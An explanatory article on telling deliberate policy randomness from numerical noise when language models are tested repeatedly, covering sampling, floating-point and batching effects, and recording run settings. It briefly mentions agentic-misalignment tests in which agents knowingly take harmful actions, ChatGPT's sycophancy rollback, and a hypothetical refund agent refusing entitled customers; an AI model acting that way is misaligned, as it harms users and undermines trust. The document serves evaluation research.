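# Telling deliberate randomness from noise when language models are tested repeatedly

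## Why the same test can give a different answer twice

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often behave differently when given the same test twice. People who test models for dangerous behaviour therefore repeat a test many times and count how often the behaviour appears. Each complete repetition is called a run. The counts matter most for agents, which are models connected to tools such as databases and email so that they can act as well as write. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran simulated scenarios 20 times per model and had a second model sort the transcripts by what the agent had done.

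In an invented example, an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. An evaluator sends it the same complaint 400 times, with the same instructions, tools and settings. The shop's rules entitle this customer to a refund. In 380 runs the agent responds acceptably, by looking up the order, passing the case to a human or asking a question. In the other 20 it refuses the refund and closes the case. The evaluator has to explain this 5% refusal rate, but she can't do so from the count alone, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same rate.

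### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each choice, the model processes all the text so far, including hidden instructions and the results of earlier tool calls, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary.

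Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, work through the arithmetic with a vocabulary of only four tokens, each standing for an action in a refund dispute. (A real model would need several tokens to name an action, which does not affect the argument.) The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h. Each token i has a learned list of its own, w_i, and a learned constant, b_i. Its score is

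z_i = w_i · h + b_i

where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. In the example h is (1.0, 0.5). The token for looking up the order has the list (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, so it scores 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. Escalating the case to a human scores 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0, and denying the request −1.0.

A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

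p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes them add up to one. T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. At T = 1 the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 19.125, so denial gets 0.368 / 19.125, or about 1.9%. The table gives the probabilities at four temperatures. The rows for 0.5, 1 and 2 come from Hydari and Iqbal, and the row for 1.5 and the last column are calculated from the same formula.

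| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Denials expected in 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 0.518 | 0.241 | 0.191 | 0.050 | 20 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 31 |

The model's scores are the same in every row. Denials go from almost none to about one run in thirteen because of a setting that the evaluator controls.

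A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which here is looking up the order, whatever the temperature. It is also called "temperature 0", though programs treat that setting as a special case because the formula cannot divide by zero. In sampling, a pseudo-random generator supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the decoder picks the token whose stretch of that interval contains the number. At temperature 1.5, looking up the order occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.518, escalation the stretch up to 0.759, asking the stretch up to 0.950, and denial the remainder. A draw of 0.30 therefore selects looking up the order, while 0.97 selects denying the refund.

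The generator is a deterministic program. Its whole sequence of numbers follows from a starting number, the seed, so two runs with the same seed, input and computed probabilities produce the same tokens. For this reason Hydari and Iqbal warn against equating "stochastic" with "unrepeatable". The 400 runs in the refund case must therefore have differed in some way, if only in the seed.

Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling with p set to 0.9 keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. At temperature 1.5, the three acceptable actions together reach 95%, so the decoder would discard denial and the evaluator would count no refusals from the same model.

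The decoder adds each token it picks to the text, and the model computes the next scores from the longer text, so a single changed token can alter every later probability. In a chat, the result may be only a different phrasing. In an agent, software reads the output as a command, a tool executes it, and the tool's output is added to the text for the next round. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that asks for records marked "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by a few tokens and can return different customers. Similarly, one early draw may determine whether the shop's agent retrieves the record that entitles the customer to a refund.

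### What could produce 20 refusals in 400 runs

The toy model at temperature 1.5 happens to give the right count, but so would any of the following.

- Numerical noise shifts the probabilities slightly between runs. Computers round their numbers, so the order of the additions can change the last digits, and in 20 runs this tips a near-tie between two tokens the other way.
- The probabilities stay fixed and the sampler makes an unlucky draw. In 20 runs the agent writes "not eligible" where "now eligible" was far more probable, and then acts on what it has written.
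- The environment or the grader varies. The order database times out in 20 runs and the agent, finding no order, refuses; or the judge, the model that labels each run, mistakes a polite request for a receipt for a refusal.
- The model gives real weight to more than one action. One clause in the shop's rules could seem to exclude the claim, and the agent relies on it in 5% of runs, in varying words.
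- The model randomises on purpose. It refuses one claim in twenty so that fraudsters cannot learn which claims always succeed.
- The model responds in a fixed way to a detail of the prompt that nobody noticed. It refuses whenever a hidden timestamp shows one particular date.

Faults in the grader are easy to underestimate because its labels look like facts about the model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models, reports that measured rates of harmful agent behaviour depend on both the choice of grader and the batch in which the evaluator ran the test.

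The timestamp can come from a chat template, the code that arranges messages into the input a model expects. Many openly available models come with one. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, point out that many of these templates write today's date into a preamble that the user does not see, so an unchanged test can send a different prompt each day. Suppose the evaluator ran the refund test 20 times a day for 20 days, and the agent refused every time on one day and never on the others. That is 20 refusals in 400 runs, or 5%, but the agent did the same thing in all 20 runs on any given day. The 5% therefore depends on how many days the test happened to cover.

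Inspecting the prompt does not always reveal a detail like the date. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1's provider inserts the date on its own servers, out of the evaluator's reach. The paper also explains that an irrelevant date can affect the answer by nudging the choice of the first few tokens, after which the differences grow. A fixed rule that depends on the date therefore looks random to anyone who cannot see the date.

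### Why "random" and "noise" are not synonyms

Some of these explanations concern the model's policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the set of probabilities a model gives to its possible actions in a given situation. These differ from token probabilities because many texts can amount to the same action. The probability of refusing the refund, for example, is the total probability of every text that ends in a refusal. A model can therefore vary its wording in every run even when its policy assigns all the probability to one action.

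Policy stochasticity means that a policy gives non-negligible probability to two or more materially different actions, such as paying and refusing. Deliberate randomisation is policy stochasticity that serves a purpose, such as being unpredictable in a game or meeting a user's request for a random choice. Instability means that a model's action changes for no purpose, because of numerical noise, chance token draws or irrelevant wording. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) draws a related contrast between failing by systematically pursuing the wrong goal and failing by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal.

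People also give different answers when offered the same choice twice, and economists have tried to explain why. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) sorts most earlier models into two classes: those in which people's preferences shift from moment to moment, and those in which preferences are stable but people make mistakes. The paper adds a model in which people vary their answers deliberately because they prefer a lottery over the options to any single option. The recorded choices may look similar in all three cases.

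An unlucky draw is especially hard to tell from a spread policy in a language model, because the sampler draws a token in both cases. The difference lies in where the probability of refusal comes from. If it comes from one slip, such as "not" for "now", the refusals should trace back to that slip. If the model gives weight to refusing itself, it will also refuse in other wordings and through other lines of reasoning. Deliberate randomisation requires still more. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that playing a mixed strategy well takes both a suitable choice of probabilities and unpredictable choices that follow them. A refusal rate of 5% is not evidence of either until someone can explain why 5% would suit the model's situation.

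A spread policy becomes visible only through sampling. Under greedy decoding, the toy model looks up the order 400 times out of 400, and the evaluator never learns that denial had a probability of 5%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) criticizes current testing practice on this point, calling it "a category error" to treat language models as deterministic programs. Hydari and Iqbal, however, think it imprecise to call a model inherently stochastic, because the same model can run with greedy decoding or with sampling and, under controlled conditions, computes the same probabilities every time. Their description is more accurate, and it strengthens the case for repeated sampling. If the probabilities are a stable property of the model, then the 5% chance of denial is as much a fact about the model as its most likely answer, and repeated sampling is the way to measure it.

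"Random" describes how the decoder picks a token. Calling a result "noise" makes the further claim that the variation carries no information about what the evaluator wants to know, and that claim needs its own evidence. Evaluators can also mistake accidental variation for deliberate randomness. Greedy decoding on a large shared service still produces some variation, but a footnote in Columbia University's course notes *Lec 10* observes that this is not sampling from the model's distribution. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 and sees 20 refusals in 400 runs has therefore not shown that the model's policy has a 5% chance of refusal.

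### What turns on the answer

If the order database timed out or the judge mislabelled the transcripts, the evaluator should repair the test and run it again. Retraining the model to fix a fault in the grader would waste effort and might damage sound behaviour. But a timeout can also reveal a defect in the agent. Databases fail in real shops too, and an agent that refuses refunds whenever one does needs fixing.

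Numerical noise is a reason to rerun the test under controlled settings, but it does not automatically rule out a problem with the model. Under greedy decoding, rounding can change which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost equally probable. If those tokens were harmless words early in the answer, the refusal was an accidental result of how the text continued from there. But if the near-tie was between paying and refusing, the model was close to refusing in all 400 runs.

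When refusals are part of the model's policy, more runs only measure the refusal rate more precisely. To change the rate, developers have to change the model, its instructions or its decoder. They sometimes withdraw a model because of behaviour that training introduced. *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how changes in ChatGPT's later training made it more sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree) in April 2025. OpenAI rolled the model back and revised the training objective.

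The strongest reason to delay a release is a model that understands the harm and still goes ahead in some runs. Lynch and colleagues note that such a model needs different safeguards from one that fails to see the harm. Clearer refund rules may be enough for an agent that misread them, but would do little for one that read them correctly. An agent that refuses in only one run in twenty will show no refusals in about 60% of ten-run tests. To tell such cases apart, the evaluator has to intervene, as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does when it changes a model's situation and observes the effect on its behaviour.

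Refusals caused by random sampling still matter, though this is the explanation most likely to lead an evaluator to drop the matter. The shop's agent will sample its tokens in service just as it did in the test. If it handles a million valid claims under the same conditions, a 5% refusal rate means 50,000 customers do not get their money back, whether or not anything in the model favoured refusing them.

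## How batching, hardware and number formats change the output

An evaluator can use greedy decoding to rule out unlucky draws, but the same prompt often still gives different text on different runs. This happens because the way computers add numbers can slightly change the model's probabilities from run to run.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent to place the point. A machine that keeps three significant digits can store 1230 and 4 exactly, but it rounds their sum, 1234, to 1230. Adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238 rounds to 1240. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

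*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example. A short program added the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and produced 102 different totals.

These errors are larger in formats that keep fewer digits. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with 7 binary digits of fraction. FP16 has 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 has 23. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078125, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If the 1 comes earlier, each small number is rounded away and the total stays at 1. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

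### Why the order changes between runs

Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores work in parallel. According to an older explanation of varying output, the cores finish in an unpredictable order and each adds its result to a common total as it finishes, so the order of the additions changes from run to run. Yuan and colleagues describe this mechanism, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage as an example of what it calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis.

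The Lab bases its objection on an experiment that anyone with a GPU can repeat. The Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times, and every product matched the first to the last bit. Some GPU programs add numbers in the order they arrive, but the forward pass, the computation that turns a text into token scores, normally uses no such programs. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests again will compute the same scores.

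A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, which grows and shrinks as requests arrive and finish. Each operation runs in a kernel, a small GPU program, and the software divides a kernel's work among the cores according to the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-core chip that has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one request. If the request is alone, each core adds two of the numbers and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests are waiting, there is enough work to give each core whole requests, so one core adds all four numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The other requests change the order of the additions even though their numbers don't enter the sum.

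Thinking Machines Lab finds this problem in three parts of the forward pass:

- Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, which requires a sum over the whole list. In a large batch each core handles complete lists. In a small one, several cores may share a list so that none stands idle.
- Matrix multiplication computes each output as a long sum of products. For small batches the software may split that sum among cores, or use a different chip instruction that has its own internal order.
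- Attention gathers information from the earlier tokens, so its sums run along the length of the text. While a model is generating, each request contributes only one new token at a time. The software then splits the earlier text into pieces to keep the cores busy, and the number of pieces can depend on the load.

Standard kernels for these operations are not batch-invariant, meaning a request's result depends on how many others the server processes with it. A user cannot see or control the other requests, so the output looks random to them even though the server follows fixed rules. The Lab considers this the main reason nearly all hosted models vary at temperature 0, and notes that it applies to other kinds of chips too. It also affects an evaluator with a private machine. If she sends all 400 refund complaints at once, the machine processes them in batches, which shrink as the shorter answers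 finish.

Besides changing the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in chunks, or store the results of a prompt's opening and reuse them when another request begins the same way. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured these effects with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and the model Llama3.1-8B. With vLLM's default settings, the token scores matched exactly in 177 of 296 comparisons between different batches, 49 of 90 between different chunk sizes, and only 3 of 14 between a fresh computation and one that reused stored results. Reuse matters particularly for repeated tests, because the first run of a prompt may compute everything from scratch while later runs reuse its results. Run 1 can therefore differ from run 2 even on an otherwise idle machine.

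Even an identical batch does not always give identical results. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis*, a 2026 study of memory use in language models, reports that an immediate rerun of the same computation on Nvidia's GH200 hardware matched exactly at only 30% of token positions. A setting meant to enforce deterministic behaviour did not help. The cause was one attention routine in an Nvidia software library, and reruns matched everywhere once the researchers disabled it. Running an identical batch twice is a quick way to check for this kind of problem before attributing differences to load.

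### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

To see how much greedy decoding varies in practice, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each from Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, using the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Since no version appeared more than 78 times, the 992 must have split repeatedly later on.

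An evaluator counting "New York City" would report a rate of 0.8%. That rate reflects how often the server's arithmetic happened to put the phrase ahead, and it could be quite different under another hour's traffic. It does not measure the model's probability of writing "New York City", which may well be close to its probability of writing "Queens".

Yuan and colleagues looked at the probabilities at such a fork. In one run of a reasoning model, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Even the larger gap, in the first run, is small in terms of the scores from which softmax computes the probabilities, because a ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 corresponds to a score difference of 0.125. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if both scores fell in that range, rounding one of them to its neighbour would be enough to make them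 equal.

Softmax also determines which tokens are exposed. When two tokens share nearly all the probability, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes the first token's probability p by about

p × (1 − p) × δ

With δ at 0.125, a probability of 50% moves by about 3 percentage points, one of 95% by 0.6 and one of 99% by 0.1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in tests of four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei chip. Each question was run 50 times in batches with other questions. The scores moved by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely, but the probabilities moved most between about 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

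The movement was similar in size across the four models, the four chips, and versions of one model from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that when one model's answers vary more than another's, this is probably because it writes longer answers or more often has several plausible next tokens. They suggest that an evaluator could estimate a model's exposure from the token probabilities of a single run. This would identify where an answer could diverge, but not whether the divergence would change anything that matters.

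The formula also limits what numerical noise can explain in the refund case. Suppose denial has a probability of 5% at the point where the agent names its action. Raising its score by 0.125 increases that to 5.6%. Greedy decoding would still never choose denial, and a sampler would choose it only slightly more often. At temperature 0, rounding can cause a denial only if two tokens are nearly tied, either at that point or earlier in the text.

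### Twelve ways to run the same test

Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects test scores. They used four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including two reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. They ran each model on the same tests under greedy decoding in 12 configurations: two types of GPU (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated all of this in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

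The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
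| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

FP32 almost removes the variation. FP16 usually gives steadier scores than BF16, but in two of the eight comparisons it gives less steady ones.

The figure of 9.15 points is a standard deviation, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", and the gap between the best and worst configurations is wider. It amounts to about three questions, since each of the 30 is worth 3.3 points. In the six configurations that used A100 GPUs, the model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16, but 13 every time in FP32. If the model had instead had an independent 45% chance of solving each question, which would give the same average, its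 score would have had a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Changing the hardware and batch size therefore varied its greedy score about as much as random answering would have. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about one point, or five questions in 500.

Rounding errors have more chances to change a token when a model reasons at length. Suppose each token has a 1 in 5,000 chance of changing. A 200-token answer then has about a 4% chance of containing a changed token, and a 10,000-token answer about 86%. A change early in the reasoning can lead to a different method and result. Yuan and colleagues also found that the reasoning models' top two tokens often had nearly equal probabilities.

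In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 12 answers to a MATH500 question first diverged after 65 tokens on average, and nearly every question was affected. In FP16, the first divergence came after about 395 tokens, and 86% of questions were affected. In FP32, it came after about 1,800 tokens and affected few questions (the paper gives both 2.2% and 5.8%). Answer length also varied. On AIME'24 in BF16, the number of tokens this model used for a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200, compared with 211 for the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-7B.

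The table may nevertheless exaggerate how much worse reasoning models are. The two non-reasoning models solved only about 11% and 4% of the AIME'24 problems when Yuan and colleagues sampled them many times. If a model gets a problem wrong however its text varies, the variation doesn't affect its score. Qwen2.5-7B's responses diverged on every AIME'24 problem in BF16, yet its accuracy hardly changed. On MATH500, where all four models get more answers right, the difference between the two kinds of model is much smaller.

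Yuan and colleagues compared different GPUs and GPU counts while holding batch size fixed, and found that token probabilities varied less in larger batches. Fu and colleagues repeated the same question in batches of a given size on a single GPU, and found that token probabilities varied more in larger batches. Because the setups differed, the two results are not direct opposites. Neither is a good reason to prefer a particular batch size for testing.

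Switching from greedy decoding to sampling does not remove numerical noise, even with a fixed seed, because a shift in the probabilities can move the boundary between two tokens past the random number used to select one. Averaging over many sampled runs reduces the noise. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the mean AIME'24 score over 16 runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. With 64 runs, this fell to 0.4, compared with 0.7 for FP32. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars where the budget allows, and FP32 for a single greedy run.

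An average can also hide changes in individual answers. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, used greedy decoding on fixed hardware and varied only the server load, sending the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test eight at a time, 64 at a time or all at once. Qwen3-30B's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because answers that became wrong roughly offset those that became right. Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16, and its accuracy also moved by only 0.3 points. A test of whether a model fails on one particular problem could therefore give a different result when the server is busier.

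### More GPUs and more experts

Spreading a model over several GPUs also changes the order of addition. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of the weights in every layer. For some matrix multiplications, each GPU computes part of every sum, and the GPUs then combine their parts. For example, one GPU might add eight numbers from left to right. Two GPUs would add four numbers each and combine the two subtotals, and four GPUs would add two each and combine the four subtotals. The grouping depends on the number of GPUs, even when the batch stays the same.

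*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a fixed sampling seed on one, two, four and eight GPUs and three batch sizes, again making 12 configurations. Qwen3-8B produced 12 different outputs per AIME'24 problem, one for each configuration. Kernels that are insensitive to batch size reduced this to an average of 7.87. This is close to the maximum of 8 (1 + 1 + 3 + 3) expected because these kernels made the three batch sizes agree on one GPU and on two, but not on four or eight. Changing only the number of GPUs moved the model's accuracy by over 4%, or slightly more than one problem in 30.

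They solve this by adding numbers in a fixed tree. The kernels add neighbouring numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, within and between GPUs. Eight numbers are always added as ((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h)). Two GPUs can take one half each, or four GPUs one pair each, without changing any step of the sum. With this method, each of the four models tested gave identical outputs in every configuration. On four GPUs, the full set of deterministic kernels made Qwen3-8B 22% to 63% slower.

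In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding error can change the choice of expert as well as the choice of token. Many layers in these models contain separate subnetworks, called experts, and a router scores the experts for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, gives an example in which a token goes to experts 2 and 7 under one numerical setup and to experts 2 and 8 under another. Different weights then process the token, so the resulting change may be much larger than the rounding error that caused it.

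It is less certain how much this matters in testing. Near-ties between experts are common, at least early in training. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) reports that they made up 2.7% of routing decisions with 8 experts and 23.3% with 64, in models of the same total size. Yet the models' outputs did not drift further apart as the number of experts rose, apparently because many small experts do similar work. In serving, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) counted how many different answers a prompt produced as the batch changed. The counts were one and two for two ordinary models, and two and an average of 3.8 for two mixture-of-experts models. The comparison did not match the models for size or family, and the experiment did not record which experts the routers selected.

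The *Detent* results support this, since text from Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, changed more often than text from Llama-3.1-70B, which is not one. But the two models also differ in size and training, so while it is reasonable to expect more variation from a mixture-of-experts model, it is premature to attribute any particular change to the router.

### Fixing the order or reducing the error

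Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For normalisation and matrix multiplication, the kernels always divide the work the same way, even when another way would be faster. For attention, the kernel must also split the earlier text into pieces of a fixed length, rather than into as many equal pieces as there are cores to fill. A text of 1,000 tokens becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232 at every load. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

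Making the output deterministic slows generation. On one GPU running Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the default kernels. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42. The slowdown can be much greater on larger systems, where Zhao and colleagues measured a throughput loss of up to 74% with the batch-invariant kernels in vLLM.

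Later designs recover much of the lost speed. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and make every batch look the same size by processing each prompt alone and filling empty places in the batch with dummy tokens. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text quickly, checks it with a slower fixed computation and goes back wherever the two disagree. Xin and colleagues fix only the choices that let the batch affect the arithmetic. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard one, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes in common serving software. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 uses batch-invariant kernels in both training and serving, with what *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls minimal overhead.

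Such guarantees hold only for a fixed setup. Those of Zhao and colleagues, for instance, no longer apply if the GPU type, software version, number format or number of GPUs changes. Support also varies by model. Qin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of two leading serving programs still gave mismatched scores on the small model Gemma3-4B, including when only the batch changed.

Yuan and colleagues instead shrink the rounding errors until they rarely matter. Running everything in FP32 does this but doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. All the arithmetic is then done in FP32, but memory use is 34% lower than with full FP32. With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 13 AIME'24 problems in each of the six A100 configurations,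 as it did in FP32. On MATH500, outputs still diverged for fewer than 3.4% of questions.

Batch-invariant kernels leave the rounding errors in place but make them the same every time, so they can guarantee an exact repeat on the same setup. Higher precision gives no such guarantee, because the order of addition still changes, but it also reduces differences between GPU types. Even with FP32, 24% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers diverged somewhere across the 12 configurations on the hardest set of long programming tasks that Yuan and colleagues used.

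Neither remedy makes the repeated answer more representative of the model, since greedy decoding still doesn't show the other answers the model could give. With greedy decoding in FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a perfectly reproducible score of 43%, or 13 problems out of 30. When Yuan and colleagues sampled the same model 64 times per problem at a temperature of 0.7, also in FP32, its average score was more than ten points higher, between 53% and 56% in every configuration.

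## Fixing and recording the settings of a run

An evaluator can make runs repeatable without greedy decoding by fixing the seed and everything that determines the token probabilities. The model then samples the same answer every time. How much she can fix depends mainly on whether she runs the model herself or uses it through a company's interface.

### Models the evaluator runs herself

When a model has open weights, which anyone can download, the evaluator controls the server. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation describes a deterministic mode, turned on by a single switch, that makes the output independent of batch size and request order. SGLang, another common serving program, has a similar mode.

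The vLLM mode was still in beta in November 2026. At first it worked only on Nvidia's H-series and B-series GPUs, but it now also works on Nvidia chips back to the A100 generation, several AMD Instinct GPUs and some Intel ones. The developers have checked it on a list of models and say that others may work too. Gemma3-4B, the model on which Qin and colleagues found mismatched scores, is not on the list, and Qwen3-Next-80B was on an earlier version of the list but not the current one. It is therefore worth testing the mode before relying on it. The evaluator can send the refund complaint once to an idle server and once among 63 other requests, with the same seed, and compare the two answers token by token.

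The sample requests in the documentation use a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42. An evaluator who copied one of them 400 times would get the same answer 400 times, and so either no refusals or 400. She should instead use seeds 1 to 400, so that the runs vary as they would in service. If run 217 ends in a refusal, she can reproduce it with seed 217. Different test questions should also have different seeds, because a shared seed gives every question the same series of random numbers, and their chance errors are then not independent.

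### Models behind a company's interface

Companies have been withdrawing these controls from their hosted models, especially from reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 from a GPT-5 model received an error saying that the model supports only the default value of 1. According to another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature if the request leaves out the reasoning setting, but GPT-5 does not. According to the same post, the default amount of reasoning keeps changing from one model to the next, so it is worth stating the amount in every request.

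Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most probable tokens) in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* states that the servers ignore all three, so a test that sets temperature to 0 runs without an error while the model samples as usual. The guide suggests controlling determinism through the level of thinking and a response schema, a template that the answer must fit. Neither determines which answer is sampled, since a model restricted by a schema to "pay" or "refuse" can still produce either. Even for models that applied the temperature setting, Google Cloud described answers at temperature 0 as only "mostly deterministic".

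OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic removed the same three settings from Claude Opus 4.7. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenRouter ignores the settings if a request to either model includes them. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* adds that users of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cannot switch off thinking or write the opening words of the model's answer.

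Seeds are less well documented. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites 2024 documentation in which OpenAI offered a seed but promised only "mostly consistent" output. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* includes a sample request to Gemini 3.5 Flash with a seed of 5. An interface may accept a seed that has little effect. An evaluator can easily check this by sending one request ten times with the same seed and ten times with different seeds. If the first ten answers vary as much as the second ten, the seed is useless for repeating a run.

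For tests of harmful behaviour, a temperature that the evaluator cannot change is less of a problem than it might seem. The shop cannot change it either, so the evaluator is at least testing the model at the temperature the shop's customers will get.

### Noticing that the model has changed

A model's name doesn't always identify one model. OpenAI lists dated versions such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13" alongside undated names such as "gpt-5.1-chat-latest". A dated name is safer for a test, although the server's arithmetic and any text the provider adds to the prompt can still change.

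On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model. An evaluator who ran half of her 400 refund tests in September and half in late October, requesting Gemini 3.7 Flash each time, would have pooled the results of two models. On the same day, Google redirected Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, and it tells developers to remove the temperature setting when using 3.6 Flash. Old test code that requests 3.5 Flash at temperature 0 may now reach a different model, with a setting that no longer has any effect. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such notices, shows that Google also announced automatic routing for Gemini 4 Argon on December 1, seven weeks after its release.

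A different model can also answer a single request. Claude Fable 5.1 runs behind safety classifiers, separate systems that screen requests. When they decline a request, the response has the stop reason "refusal", and the user's software may be set to send the request to another Claude model. An evaluator who doesn't record the stop reason and the model that answered could mistake a classifier's refusal, or another model's answer, for Fable 5.1's behaviour.

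Providers make some changes without notice. OpenAI's 2024 documentation described a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each answer to help users track changes on its side. If a provider offers no such code, the evaluator can send a small set of control prompts every day. The best prompts are ones on which the model is undecided. Suppose an update raises the score of one answer by 0.5 relative to its only rival. An answer that had a probability of 50% rises to 62%, while one that had 99% rises to 99.4%. Comparing 400 answers from before the update with 400 from after it would reveal the first change but probably miss the second. If the interface returns token probabilities, which OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists as an optional output, the evaluator can compare those directly and needs far fewer answers.

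If the answers to the control prompts shift, the evaluator should not pool runs from before and after the shift. She can't tell the cause from the shift alone, since a new date in a hidden preamble could also produce one. When she compares two versions of the refund rules, she can alternate between them so that any unannounced change affects both about equally.

### What to record

Hydari and Iqbal classify the sources of variation in an agent's behavior by where they arise, from the sampler to the outside world, and suggest a way to control or replay each. The table lists what to log, based on their classification.

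| Record for each run | What a difference between two runs would suggest |
|---|---|
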